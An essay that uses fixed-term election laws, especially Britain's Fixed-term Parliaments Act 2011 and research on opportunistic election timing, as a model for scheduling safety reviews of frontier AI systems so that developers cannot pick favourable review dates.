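# Fixed-term election laws as a model for scheduled review of frontier AI systems

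## What is being compared: election dates and AI review dates

A fixed-date law sets the date of the next general election in advance. Parliamentary countries have passed such laws because the head of government usually picks the date without one. A head of government who expects to win in May and lose in October will pick May, a practice political scientists call opportunistic timing.

The same problem can arise whenever a body chooses when others will judge it. Several governments now require developers of the most capable AI systems to assess those systems for serious dangers, and some proposals would make continued use depend on passing a review. If that review had a set date but developers could request it early, a developer could choose, much as a prime minister can, between going early while the results look good and waiting.

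### Who picks an election date

In a parliamentary system, voters elect a legislature, and whoever can command a majority in it forms the government. The Institute for Government's *Confidence motions and parliament* explains that British governments stay in office only while they have the "confidence" of the House of Commons, the elected chamber. This usually goes untested, because a party with more than half the seats can assume it has the chamber's support. It is tested when members vote on a motion of no confidence, or when the government loses a vote so central to its programme that members plainly no longer support it. A defeated government either resigns in favour of another or seeks an election. Of the last four British governments to lose confidence motions, two resigned (in 1895 and January 1924) and two sought an election (in October 1924 and March 1979).

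A UK general election begins with dissolution, the formal ending of a parliament. Every seat in the Commons falls vacant, and polling day follows 25 working days later, according to the House of Commons Library's *Dissolution of Parliament*. The monarch has the legal power to dissolve parliament but by convention does so only when the prime minister asks. There is no known case of a monarch refusing a modern prime minister's request, according to the Institute for Government's *Calling a general election*. The firm limit on timing is parliament's maximum term, currently five years.

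Under the traditional arrangement, the person with the most to lose from the result sets the election date and can keep it secret. In *Fixed Term Parliaments*, a University College London briefing, Hazell (2010) found that between 1945 and 1970 the announcement came on average 16 days before dissolution. In February 1974 it came one day before, and from then until 2010 the gap was rarely more than a week. Hazell repeats a comparison popular with British reformers since the early 1990s, which likens the prime minister to an athlete who arrives at the track already in running shoes and fires the starting pistol. A prime minister could also use the power as a threat. In 1993, when John Major faced a rebellion in his own party over the Maastricht Treaty on European union, he could warn the rebels that defeating him might mean an election.

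A fixed-date law sets the election date in statute instead of leaving the choice to the prime minister. It seldom rules out early elections. If no party can form a government that the legislature will support, there has to be a way to call a new election, and nearly every country with fixed terms provides one. Hazell ranks countries by how freely they allow early elections. Norway, at one extreme, allows none. Next come countries that allow them on stated conditions, and then those, like France, whose leaders have used the exceptions so freely that the term is fixed only in name. At the other extreme, the executive decides when to hold elections, as in Britain before its 2011 Act.

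Not every early election is opportunistic, which complicates the case for fixing dates. Anthony Eden called one in April 1955, nine days after succeeding Winston Churchill as prime minister. He may well have expected to win, but a new leader also has a legitimate reason to seek a mandate early. A developer that has just rebuilt a model's safeguards could offer a similar reason for wanting an early review.

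### What a review of a frontier AI model involves

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation, and legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the California and New York laws both set the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Illinois adopted the same figure in July 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *AI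 View*, 2026).

In a review of such a model, testers examine what it can do, especially anything dangerous. They also check whether its developer can control it and whether the safeguards against misuse work, ideally with help from outside experts. The developer or reviewer then writes a risk assessment, which is the basis for deciding whether to release the model without restriction, release it with added safeguards, or not release it. Anderljung and colleagues want the assessment repeated whenever significant new information about the model's capabilities emerges after release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and users find ways to get more out of a model than its developer did.

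The same paper discusses a licence to deploy a frontier model, which the developer would keep for as long as it could show compliance with a set of safety standards. Scheduled reauthorisation goes further because permission to keep the system in use lapses on a set date unless the system passes a new review. Under an open-ended licence, a regulator with doubts must gather evidence and move to withdraw the licence, probably against resistance. With an expiry date, the developer must come forward, and the permission ends if nobody acts.

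### What governments require now

As of December 2026, no government is known to issue a general licence for frontier models that expires on a set date. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, examines six American state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and two voluntary schemes. All of them include four duties: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. Licensing is not one of the shared duties, although OpenAI was calling for licences in 2023. The comparison includes nothing from China, so it cannot show that no government issues such a licence. Britain was still relying on voluntary safeguards in August 2026, though TLT's *AI Brief August 2026* (2026) reports that the responsible minister was prepared to consider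 formal regulation if those stopped working.

The American federal position is harder to describe. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. But the executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* argues that such a requirement now exists in practice, citing a reported call in which the commerce secretary warned OpenAI's chief executive against releasing a model without prior approval. That may be right, but the control it describes applies when a model is released, which is different from a permission that expires later.

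Governments have pieces of scheduled reauthorisation, in separate places. In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It must renew the statement every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This resembles a permission with an end date, but the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and ownership, and nobody tests a model before accepting it.

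The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would have an independent assessor report at least every six months on whether the largest developers' precautions against catastrophe were adequate. It would not require models to be reauthorised periodically, and a bad report would not by itself take a model out of use. Election law therefore has to be compared with the closest matches to scheduled reauthorisation, which are audits, periodic reports, certificates that expire, and proposals.

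### How the two sides correspond

| Elections | AI review | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Developer | A government runs against rivals; a developer has to meet a standard |
| Voters | Reviewer | Voters may decide on any grounds; a reviewer applies tests, and the developer may be paying |
| Term of office | Authorisation period | The developer may modify or replace the model before the period ends |
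| Early call | Early review | A prime minister's request almost always succeeds; a reviewer could refuse a developer's |
| No-confidence vote | Event trigger | Members of parliament simply vote; somebody must establish that the event has happened |

An early call is a decision to hold an election before its scheduled date, and an early review is one held ahead of schedule at the developer's request. An event trigger is a rule that requires a review after a certain kind of event, such as an accident or a large gain in capability. It can force a review on a developer that would rather wait, much as a no-confidence vote can force an election on a reluctant government.

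The resemblance fails if the incumbent can set off the trigger. German chancellors arranged to lose confidence votes in 1982 and 2005 to get early elections.

The comparison is weakest in the first row of the table, and the difference changes the reason for fixing a date. The starting-pistol complaint is about fairness between competitors. Rival companies may object when a developer times its review well, but the people who rely on the result have the most at stake. Suppose a model's safeguards work well in some months and badly in others, as its developer changes them and attackers find new ways around them. A pass in a month the developer picked is weaker evidence about the other months than a pass on a date it did not help choose. The main reason to fix AI review dates is therefore to get better evidence.

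### Calendar rules, interval rules and the clock reset

A *calendar rule* sets the date of the next review regardless of what happened before it. If that date is 1 March 2029, a developer that requests an early review and passes it on 1 March 2028 must still undergo the scheduled review a year later.

An *interval rule* sets a maximum time since the last review, so holding one early changes the deadline for the next. Britain's current election law works this way, giving each parliament a maximum of five years from the day it first meets. The current parliament first met on 9 July 2024, and the Institute for Government puts the last possible date for the next election at 15 August 2029. If a prime minister called an early election and the new parliament met on 9 July 2027, it could sit until 9 July 2032. An interval rule stops an incumbent from postponing judgement indefinitely but still lets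 the incumbent choose a favourable moment within the limit, which was the original complaint about British elections.

Ordinary legal language often blurs the difference between a fixed date and a maximum interval. A duty to hold an "annual" review could mean every March or within twelve months of the last review. The difference would matter a good deal to a developer that wanted to move its review date.

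A *clock reset* is a rule that an early election or early review starts a new full term. Interval rules have this effect automatically, but a law that names dates can have it too. The bill that became Britain's 2011 Act scheduled ordinary elections for May every five years, but restarted the count after an early election. In Hazell's example, a dissolution in October 2011 would have moved the next scheduled election from May 2015 to May 2016.

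Suppose a full term is *T* years and the government calls an early election after *t* years, with *T* − *t* left. If it wins and the clock resets, it has *T* years, a gain of *t*. Under a calendar rule, the gain is zero. Considering time in office alone, the incentive to call an early election under a reset rule therefore grows as the term runs down. Hazell thinks this may have influenced Stephen Harper, the Canadian prime minister who called an early election in 2008 with about a year left in his term and four more years to win.

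Under a calendar rule, a government might still have other reasons to call an early election, such as wanting a larger majority for the time remaining. The rule also gives opposition parties, not just the incumbent, less reason to seek an early election, because the winner serves only the rest of the term.

### Three questions for every case

Laws combine fixed dates and exceptions in many ways, and a law's label is a poor guide to how much choice it leaves over timing. Three questions help show how these laws differ.

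1. Who may bring the date forward? Under the traditional British practice it was the prime minister. The 2010 bill required two thirds of all members of the Commons, or a lost confidence vote with no new government within 14 days. For an AI system it could be the developer, the reviewer, a regulator, or anyone able to show that a triggering event had occurred. When a regulator orders an early review after an accident, the developer has not chosen the moment, and there is no opportunism to worry about. When the developer asks, there may be, and much then depends on whether anyone can say no.

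2. What does an early success earn? At one extreme it earns a full new term and at the other no extra time at all. A developer might gain something even then, because it could show the result to customers or investors. But it would still have to face the next review on the original date, with whatever had gone wrong in the meantime.

3. What does an early failure cost? A prime minister who calls an early election and loses it gives up the rest of the term along with the office, and that risk keeps many of them from trying. A developer would run a comparable risk only if failing an early review ended its existing permission there and then. If the old permission carried on until its original date, the developer could fail, fix what the reviewer had found, and ask again, having lost little beyond the fee.

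## What governments gain by choosing the date, and what they do when they cannot

A prime minister who can call an election in any month must weigh the risk of losing the rest of the term against the risk of facing voters later in worse conditions. The government has only its best guess about how either choice will turn out. Schleiter and Tavits make this point in *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* (2016), drawing partly on Nathan Balke's 1990 article on the rational timing of parliamentary elections.

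### The calculation behind an early call

Mathematicians call this a stopping problem. At each step the player either stops and takes what is on offer, or carries on and faces the same choice again. For a government that wants as much time in office as possible, and looks at the question once a month, the problem can be written in one line:

*J*(*t*, *s*) = max { *p*(*s*) × *V* , 1 + E[*J*(*t* + 1, *s′*)] }

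*J* is the number of further months in office the government can expect when *t* months of the term have passed and its standing in the polls is *s*. The first entry in the brackets is the value of calling an election now, which is the chance of winning, *p*(*s*), times the value of a new term, *V*. *V* includes the prospect of winning again after that term, and a defeat counts as zero. The second entry is the value of waiting, which is one more month in office plus the average value (E) of facing the choice again next month, when the polls will have moved to *s′*. The government should call the election when the first entry is larger, and it can no longer wait once the term runs out.

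The less time a government has left in its term, the lower the chance of winning it needs to justify an early election. Suppose a term lasts 60 months and the government has a 50% chance of winning any election held on the last possible day. A new term is then worth 120 months in office on average, the 60 months of that term plus half of another 120. With 36 months left, waiting until the end is worth 36 + 60 = 96 months, so an early election gives the government more time in office on average only if its chance of winning is above 96/120, or 80%. That threshold falls to 60% with 12 months left and 52.5% with three months left.

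A government that chooses its election date can do better than wait for the last day of its term, because it can call the election in any good month before then. If it wins, it can choose the date of the next election too. Keppo, Smith and Davydov (2008), in *Optimal Electoral Timing*, therefore treat this power as a renewable American option. In finance, an American option lets its holder trade at an agreed price on any day up to an expiry date. The holder of a European option can trade only on the expiry date, which is roughly the position of a government with a fixed term.

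In their model, support for the parties is mean-reverting, so large leads and large deficits both tend to shrink. A government far ahead should expect to lose some of its lead by waiting, which is a reason to call an election. They fitted the model to the rivalry between Labour and the Conservatives in Britain since 1945, and it explains the timing of elections fairly well. An earlier version by Keppo, Smith and Davydov (2006), which used polls from 1943 to 2005, excluded three elections that weak governments had little choice about. The published estimate is that being able to choose the date roughly doubles how long an incumbent can expect its current run in power to last. This assumes the government times elections perfectly, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a record of what prime ministers have gained.

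British prime ministers have behaved much as the falling bar implies. In *Election Timing in Majoritarian Parliaments*, Alastair Smith (2003; not the Smith who worked with Keppo) estimated the chance that the prime minister would call an election on each day of every British parliament from 1945 to 1999, if none had been called yet. The chance stayed fairly flat for three years and then rose exponentially over the last two. Nigel Lawson, who served in Margaret Thatcher's cabinet, recalled that her rule was to wait until the final year and then call an election as soon as she was confident of winning.

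Smith also found that popular governments and those with small majorities were more likely to call early elections. The second result makes sense if governments with small majorities have little to gain from the rest of their terms. After the 1950 election, Clement Attlee's Labour government had a majority of six, and its members had to stay in the Commons late on most nights to avoid losing votes. In 1951 an exhausted Attlee called an election he expected to lose.

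### What voters can infer from an early call

In *Election Timing*, first published in 2004, Smith argues at length that announcing an election itself affects the vote, and that it usually hurts the government that called it.

The argument assumes that a government knows more than voters do about how the next year is likely to go. A prime minister who expects things to go well can wait, because she will probably still be ahead later. One who expects inflation or unemployment to rise has a reason to call the election before the figures come out. Governments that expect bad news therefore call early elections more often. Voters who understand this will think less of a government when it calls one, much as a reviewer might wonder why a developer wanted its model examined ahead of schedule.

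The opposition will readily point this out to voters. The working-paper version of *Election Timing in Majoritarian Parliaments* (Smith 2000) reports that when Anthony Eden called an early election in 1955, which he went on to win, the Labour politician Hugh Gaitskell replied that the real reason was "that the government are worried about the economic situation".

The inference voters draw from an early election does less damage to a government with a long record of success. Smith illustrates this with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a competent government produces good results in 70% of periods and an incompetent one in 30%, and voters begin with no idea which they have. One good period raises their estimate that the government is competent from 50% to 70%. If an early election then tells them that the next period will be bad, the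 estimate falls back to 50%. After three good periods the estimate is 92.7%, and the same signal lowers it only to 84.5%.

Harold Wilson's Labour government was in the second position in May 1970. It had just overtaken the Conservatives in the polls for the first time in three years, and Wilson called an election at once. Labour's support collapsed, and the Conservatives won 330 of the 630 seats. Thatcher also called an early election, in 1983. She and Lawson both wrote later that they had expected inflation to rise in the second half of that year. Conservative support fell from 49% in Gallup's polling before the announcement to 42.2% of the vote in June, but against a divided opposition that was enough for 397 of the 650 seats. A prime minister with a large lead can therefore call an early election, lose some support and still win comfortably.

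The theory also explains why James Callaghan did not call an election in the autumn of 1978, when most people expected one. Living standards were rising faster than they had for 20 years, and Smith suggests that Callaghan held off because he expected the improvement to continue. In March 1979 he lost a confidence vote by one.

Smith offers two pieces of statistical evidence that prime ministers call elections ahead of bad economic news, and the first is the more convincing. Prime ministers were roughly twice as likely to call an election on a given day if inflation rose by one percentage point over the next three months, and roughly three times as likely if unemployment rose by one point over the next six. Smith also reports that the earlier an election came relative to what voters had reason to expect, the worse the economy did afterwards.

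Smith also measured the penalty by comparing each government's vote with its poll rating when it announced the election. Support fell most where coming economic changes made an election much more likely than voters could have guessed from public information. The number of months left in the term made no difference by itself, so governments seem to lose support because the election surprises voters.

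But this rests on 13 or 14 elections, and polling error could explain part of it. If prime ministers call elections when their ratings are unusually high, those ratings will partly reflect error, and the vote will fall short of the polls even if voters infer nothing from the timing. Smith acknowledges this problem, and that it is worse for early elections than for late ones.

### How large the advantage is

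The book concludes that flexible timing "is not the great incumbency advantage one might imagine". Schleiter and Tavits quote this conclusion but reach a different one, based on much more evidence.

They collected 318 parliamentary elections held in 27 European countries between 1945 and June 2013. Using news reports, academic accounts and prime ministers' biographies, they sorted these into 186 regular elections, 88 that followed the failure of a government, and 44 opportunistic ones. An election counted as opportunistic only if the government had brought it about and there was evidence that it was taking advantage of its popularity, its good performance or a weak opposition. Three coders independently classified 43 elections that had elements of both failure and opportunism. They had real difficulty with 11, but leaving those out did not change the results.

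In the opportunistic elections, the prime minister's party won 39.0% of the vote on average, compared with 31.3% in regular ones. The prime minister stayed in office 75% of the time, compared with 49%. Choosing the date did not necessarily cause these gaps, because governments call early elections when they are already popular and might have done just as well by waiting.

To deal with this, Schleiter and Tavits used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how often governments call early elections but has no other link to their election results. They chose the prime minister's constitutional power to dissolve parliament, scored from 0 (as in Norway) to 10 (as in Britain until 2010). Most of the rules on dissolution date from a country's independence, a revolution or a defeat in war, long before the government in question took office, so its popularity cannot have shaped them. If parties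 led by prime ministers with more of this power tend to do better at the next election, and the power matters only because it lets them pick the date, the difference measures the electoral benefit of picking the date.

| Method, comparing opportunistic with regular elections | Gain in vote share for the prime minister's party |
|---|---|
| Simple difference in averages | 7.8 points |
| Ordinary regression, with controls for party size, growth, inflation and decade | 3.1 points |
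| Instrumental variable, no controls | 10.9 points |
| Instrumental variable, same controls | 5.0 points |
| Instrumental variable, Western Europe only | 2 to 2.25 points |

Schleiter and Tavits stress the 5-point figure, but its standard error is 2.4, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to nearly 10 points. The result also depends on a few countries. Prime ministers scored above 5 out of 10 on the scale only in Denmark, Ireland, Spain, Britain and (for four years in the 1970s) Sweden. Anything else that helps large governing parties in those countries could be mistaken for an effect of timing. Schleiter and Tavits checked for several such differences, including the number of parties in parliament, and their result held, but they accept that nobody can fully test the assumption. For a country like Britain or Canada, the Western European estimate of about 2 points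 is probably the safer guide, though their sample includes no Canadian elections.

Smaller studies had found less. Schleiter and Tavits summarise three of them:

- Roy and Alcantara (2012) ran an internet voting experiment on election timing in Canada. They found a measurable gain, but only when the election came immediately after a spell of unusually good media coverage.
- Blais and colleagues (2004) used survey data on the Canadian election of 2000, which Jean Chrétien called early. Some voters resented it, and this cost his Liberal Party votes, although he still won a majority.
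- Grofman and van Roozendaal (1994) looked at ten Dutch governments that had engineered early elections. Some gained votes and others lost them.

These findings are compatible with an average European gain of a few points, since some governments can misjudge the moment even if the average government gains. Smith's penalty is compatible with it too, because he compares the vote with the polls on the day of the announcement, while Schleiter and Tavits compare it with the vote at regular elections. Thatcher's party lost nearly 7 points between the last Gallup poll and the 1983 election, but it could still have won more than it would have a year later. The comparison with regular elections is the relevant one for a fixed-date law, because the law prevents governments from choosing a better day than the scheduled one.

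### Waiting for good conditions and creating them

A government that wants to hold an election in good times can wait for them or try to produce them. Political scientists call waiting "surfing" and producing "manipulation". In *Who Surfs, Who Manipulates?*, Kayser (2005) uses a single stopping model to work out when governments would do each.

The model predicts more surfing when the economy does well for reasons outside the government's control, when it is volatile, when future elections are hard to predict, and when the maximum term is long. In a volatile economy a good spell may not last, so the government has more reason to use it. A long maximum term gives the government more months to choose from. Surfing becomes less likely as office becomes more valuable, because a government defeated early then loses more. Manipulation also increases with the length of the maximum term, so on this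 model lengthening parliaments would encourage both kinds of opportunism.

Researchers disagreed for some years about whether governments surf, meaning that they call elections when the economy is doing well. Alesina, Cohen and Roubini found only weak evidence that they do. Palmer and Whitten (2000), in *Government competence, economic performance and endogenous election dates*, re-examined the question with new data and controls for political circumstances, and found that good economic conditions do lead governments to call elections.

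A fixed date stops a government from surfing, or calling an election during a boom, but the government still controls taxes and spending. A finance minister who knows the month of the next election years ahead can time a tax cut to reach voters just before it and delay the cost until afterwards. Economists call the resulting pattern a political budget cycle when it shows in taxes and spending, and a political business cycle when it shows in growth or unemployment. If fixing the date makes these cycles larger, governments have shifted their opportunism from election timing to the budget. This displacement could leave the public worse off, because surfing only exploits a boom, while manipulating taxes and spending can damage the economy.

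There is a respectable argument that a government could not win votes by creating a boom before a fixed election. In his working paper, Smith points out that when the election date is known, businesses and voters also know why the economy is picking up and should discount the boom. When the date is uncertain, they cannot be sure of the cause, so an artificial boom may be more effective. But calling an early election to take advantage of it would suggest that the boom was about to end.

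Governments may still have an incentive to manipulate their results under fixed dates, according to an argument Smith takes from the economist Kenneth Rogoff. If voters assume that every government inflates its results before an election and discount them accordingly, they also discount the results of an honest government, which may then have to inflate its own just to look average.

The evidence is more limited than the theory. How governments combine election timing with economic manipulation "remains poorly understood", according to *Opportunistic election timing, a complement or substitute for economic manipulation?*, a study of 20 developed parliamentary democracies. Earlier studies disagreed on whether the power to choose the date makes governments less inclined to distort the economy.

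In 2000, Smith listed 12 papers on election timing. Only two, one on Japan and one on Canada, found any sign that governments actively prepared the economy for an election. In his own British data, neither growth nor unemployment changed significantly in the six months before prime ministers called elections. Inflation tended to rise beforehand, but mostly because of the 1951 and October 1974 elections, which came so soon after the previous one that the earlier election's after-effects may explain the increase.

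On a generous reading, this supports displacement, because British prime ministers could call an election when conditions were good and so had less need to create those conditions. But we would see the same result if governments could not steer the economy accurately enough to do so. All the countries in question had flexible election dates at the time, so the results are weak evidence of what happens after a law fixes the date. A better test would follow tax and spending decisions in the same places before and after they fixed their dates, as researchers have done with election results in the Canadian provinces.

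Governments can also combine election timing with policies meant to win votes. John Howard, the Australian prime minister, called an early election in 1998 to benefit from a proposed tax reform and cuts in income tax. *Opportunistic timing and manipulation in Australian Federal Elections* (Lesmono, Tonkes and Burrage, 2009) models a government that can choose the election date and adopt policies to raise its popularity, while the opposition uses its own policies to lower it. If timing and manipulation reinforce each other, fixing the date might also reduce manipulation, because a government could no longer pair a tax cut with an early election.

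### Longer campaigns

A government loses one advantage, surprise, when the election date is known in advance. An opposition party has limited money to choose candidates, write a manifesto and organise a campaign. If it prepares soon after the last election, its manifesto may be out of date by the next, but if it saves its resources, an early election may catch it unprepared. In 1983 Thatcher announced the election on 9 May and held it on 9 June, which gave her opponents a month's notice.

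Smith found that the earlier a British election came in the term, the less notice the prime minister gave. John Major announced the 1997 election six weeks ahead, and Thatcher complained that three would have been enough. But Major had waited until the last practical date, so the date could no longer be a surprise. In Good Authority's *Why Rishi Sunak is gambling on an early U.K. general election* (2024), Smith contrasts Britain with the United States, where the opposition can plan to be at its best on a day fixed years in advance.

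This is why some argue that fixed dates lengthen campaigns. The British pattern supports the argument only indirectly, since it concerns the gap between announcement and polling day under a flexible system. Still, longer campaigns are hard to avoid when parties know the date, because they can start campaigning whenever they think their rivals might. A government can start earlier than anyone by using ministerial announcements that do not count as campaigning.

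## The United Kingdom's Fixed-term Parliaments Act, 2011 to 2022

From September 2011 to March 2022, a British prime minister could not legally choose an election date alone. Britain held three general elections in that time, and only the 2015 election took place on the scheduled day.

### Why the coalition wanted a fixed date

The 2010 election left no party with a majority. The Conservatives, with 306 of the 650 seats, formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who had 57. A flexible election date was a risk to both parties. The Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, could have dropped his partners and called an election as soon as his own party was ahead in the polls. The Liberal Democrats could have left the coalition and helped the opposition force an election.

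The negotiators spent half an hour on this, according to *The Fixed-term Parliaments Act and Votes of Confidence* by Philip Norton, a political scientist and Conservative member of the unelected House of Lords. In Norton's account, William Hague, negotiating for the Conservatives, realised that his own party was the more vulnerable, and the two sides agreed that an early election should need the votes of 55% of MPs. Non-Conservative MPs made up 53% of that parliament, so they could not force an early election on their own.

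The coalition then came under pressure to let the Commons force an election by withdrawing confidence in the government, which the 55% rule would have prevented. Its bill raised the threshold to two-thirds and added a separate route to an election through a no-confidence vote, which needed only a simple majority.

Ministers gave broader reasons in public. The UK Government's *Government response to the report of the House of Lords Constitution Committee* (2011) lists stability, less short-term thinking, and an end to "the manipulation of election dates for political advantage". The Lords committee thought the bill owed more to the coalition's immediate needs than to any settled principle. Both accounts can be true, but the bargain between the two parties explains the bill's details better than the ministers' public reasons do.

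### How much advantage there was to remove

British prime ministers had often timed elections for advantage. *Electoral incumbency advantages and the introduction of fixed parliamentary terms* (Schleiter and Belu, 2018) counts ten of the 17 elections between 1945 and 2015 as timed this way. (The paper names 18 elections, but its statistics use 17.) Prime ministers called nine of the ten while ahead in the polls, and the exception was Attlee in 1951.

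| Prime minister's party | Ten opportunistic elections | Seven others | Difference | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vote | 43.9% | 38.0% | 5.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Share of seats | 55.1% | 43.5% | 11.6 points | 11.3 points |

The estimates control for the party's result at the previous election, economic growth and unemployment. The estimate for seats is statistically stronger than the one for votes, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The estimate for votes has a standard error of 1.9 points and is significant only at the 10% level, as one might expect with 17 cases. An eleven-point gain in seat share is about 73 seats in a chamber of 650. The gain in seats can be much larger than the gain in votes because the candidate with the most votes wins each constituency, so a small national swing can change the result in many of them.

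As with the European figures, these governments might have done just as well on another date. But Schleiter and Belu point out that eight of the ten had trailed the main opposition at other times in the same term. This suggests that the choice of date mattered but does not prove it, because a government that is behind in its second year may have recovered by its fifth. They also find that only the 1970 election clearly took the public by surprise. Smith's argument that early elections lose governments votes depends on voters being surprised, so it may apply to few British elections.

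Six of the ten elections came at least four years into a five-year term. Thatcher in 1983 and Tony Blair in 2001 may have been exploiting good conditions, or keeping to a customary four-year rhythm. Schleiter and Belu separated elections called in the final year of a term from those called earlier and report that their findings held. When most of the Lords committee wanted a four-year term in 2011, ministers replied that four years looked normal only because so many prime ministers had called elections early in the hope of winning.

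### What the Act required

The *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* set polling day for 7 May 2015. Each later election was due on the first Thursday in May of the fifth calendar year after the previous one. The prime minister could postpone it by up to two months, but had to give reasons and win a vote in both Houses. The Act also removed the monarch's power to dissolve parliament at a prime minister's request.

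There were two ways to hold an election early:

- The Commons could vote for one by a two-thirds majority of all its seats, including vacant ones, which meant 434 of 650. An MP who stayed away therefore did as much to block the election as one who voted against it, and 217 absentees were enough.
- The Commons could pass a motion of no confidence in the government by a simple majority. An election followed unless the House voted its confidence in a government, either a new one or the old one, within 14 days.

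In both cases the prime minister still recommended the polling day, so MPs could agree to an early election without knowing exactly when it would be.

The no-confidence route also left a loophole. A prime minister with a majority could tell her own MPs to vote against her government, much as German chancellors had done. Ministers admitted in 2011 that they could not rule this out, but they expected the public to react so badly that no prime minister would try it, and none did.

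An early election started a new term, usually of between just over four years and just under five. The next election was due in the fifth calendar year afterwards, or in the fourth if the early election took place before the first Thursday in May. Elections held soon after early May therefore gave the longest terms. Ministers argued that without a new term there would be two kinds of government, one with a full term for its programme and one with only the time that was left. The Lords committee agreed with them on this, though it was unconvinced by the bill as a whole.

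### 2015: the date holds

The coalition lasted its full term, and the election took place on 7 May 2015. A parliamentary committee later concluded that the Act had "very clearly fulfilled its immediate political purpose", which was to keep the coalition together.

The Act's record is thin evidence that a statute can restrain a prime minister. Schleiter and Belu decline to draw any inference from a single election. One completed term also cannot show whether the government used the budget for electoral advantage when it could no longer use the election date. Schleiter (2023) warns that fixed and semi-fixed terms may strengthen the incentive to time economic policy for elections.

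Alan Beith, who chaired a Commons committee in that parliament, recalled that knowing the election date let the committee plan its scrutiny of the government years ahead. Norton was less impressed, because parliament had got through little business in the final session. Their exchange appears in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2019).

### 2017: the opposition consents

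On 18 April 2017 Theresa May, who had become prime minister the previous year, announced that she wanted an election on 8 June. The next one was not due until May 2020. An early election would reset the schedule, so a win would keep her party in office until May 2022, two years past the existing date.

May needed 434 votes and got 522, with 13 against. The Scottish National Party abstained. If Labour had abstained too, the motion would have failed, as Schleiter and Belu note. Graham Allen, who had chaired the Commons committee that examined the bill in 2010, and Andrew Blick, a constitutional historian, wrote about the vote soon after the election. They argue that Labour MPs neither thought an election necessary nor looked forward to one, but voted for it because they feared seeming to run away.

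May behaved as if she still had the old power to call elections. Parry notes in *Fixed-term parliaments and the electoral cycle* that she told audiences "I called the election", and her manifesto promised to repeal the Act. She misjudged the voters, and the Conservatives fell from 330 seats to 317, lost their majority and had to rely on the Democratic Unionist Party of Northern Ireland.

The Act was meant to stop prime ministers from choosing a favourable moment for an election. It failed to do this in 2017, even though Theresa May lost her majority, because it let her choose a moment she believed was favourable.

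### 2019: the opposition refuses, and the Commons goes round the Act

May's minority government could not get the Commons to approve its agreement on leaving the European Union. Boris Johnson replaced her in July 2019 and soon wanted an election, at first in mid-October. Labour would not support one until parliament had passed a law to prevent Britain from leaving without an agreement. In early September, four opposition parties agreed not to support an election until after a European summit in October.

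| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2017 | Early election (May) | 522 | 13 | 434 | Passed |
| 16 January 2019 | No confidence in May's government | 306 | 325 | Simple majority | Failed |
| 4 September 2019 | Early election (Johnson) | 298 | 56 | 434 | Failed |
| 9 September 2019 | Early election (Johnson) | 293 | 46 | 434 | Failed |
| 28 October 2019 | Early election (Johnson) | 299 | 70 | 434 | Failed |
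| 29 October 2019 | Bill for an election on 12 December | 438 | 20 | Simple majority | Passed |

Johnson won more votes than his opponents all three times and lost all three motions, because most opposition MPs abstained.

The day after the third defeat, Johnson introduced a bill solely to hold an election on 12 December. It became the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019, which left the 2011 Act in force and treated the new date as if it had been set under that Act, so the next scheduled election would be calculated from it as usual. A bill needs only a simple majority. With the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party willing to help, Labour could no longer block an election by abstaining, and its leader, Jeremy Corbyn, came out in favour of one. The bill became law on 31 October, two days after its introduction, and Johnson won a majority in December.

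The final vote of 438 would also have met the two-thirds requirement, but that does not mean the requirement was still working, because on 29 October Labour could only support the election or be outvoted.

### Two separate weaknesses

The Act failed in different ways in 2017 and 2019, and a remedy for one failure would not have cured the other.

In 2017 the rule worked as written, but the opposition, which had the power to refuse an early election, had its own reasons to agree. An opposition exists to replace the government, and it looks weak if it declines the chance. This would have been true at almost any threshold, and Norton told the Lords committee that changing the size of the majority would probably make little difference. Any rule that requires a reviewer's consent to an early AI review may be a weak check for the same reason if the reviewer would find it awkward to refuse.

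In 2019 the opposition refused to provide the two-thirds majority needed for an early election, and Parliament overrode the rule with a bill that needed only an ordinary majority. Britain has no written constitution that stands above ordinary statutes, so an ordinary majority can change any law, including a two-thirds requirement, whether the same parliament or an earlier one passed it. The parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act doubted that anyone could enforce a two-thirds rule unless the House of Lords was prepared to resist a bill for an early election.

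Observers drew different lessons from the Act depending on which episode they considered. Allen and Blick concluded in July 2017 that it had failed in one of its main aims, to reduce the prime minister's discretion over election dates. They thought the aim admirable and wanted to amend the law. In a separate article that year, Blick suggested that poor handling had spoiled a sound reform.

Norton gave his evidence on the morning of 4 September 2019, hours before Johnson's first defeat. He described the opposition and backbench MPs as "veto players", meaning that a prime minister could not get an early election without them. But he accepted that refusing an election had been difficult in 2017 and usually would be. He imagined a wily leader such as Harold Wilson welcoming an election in principle and finding practical reasons to vote against it.

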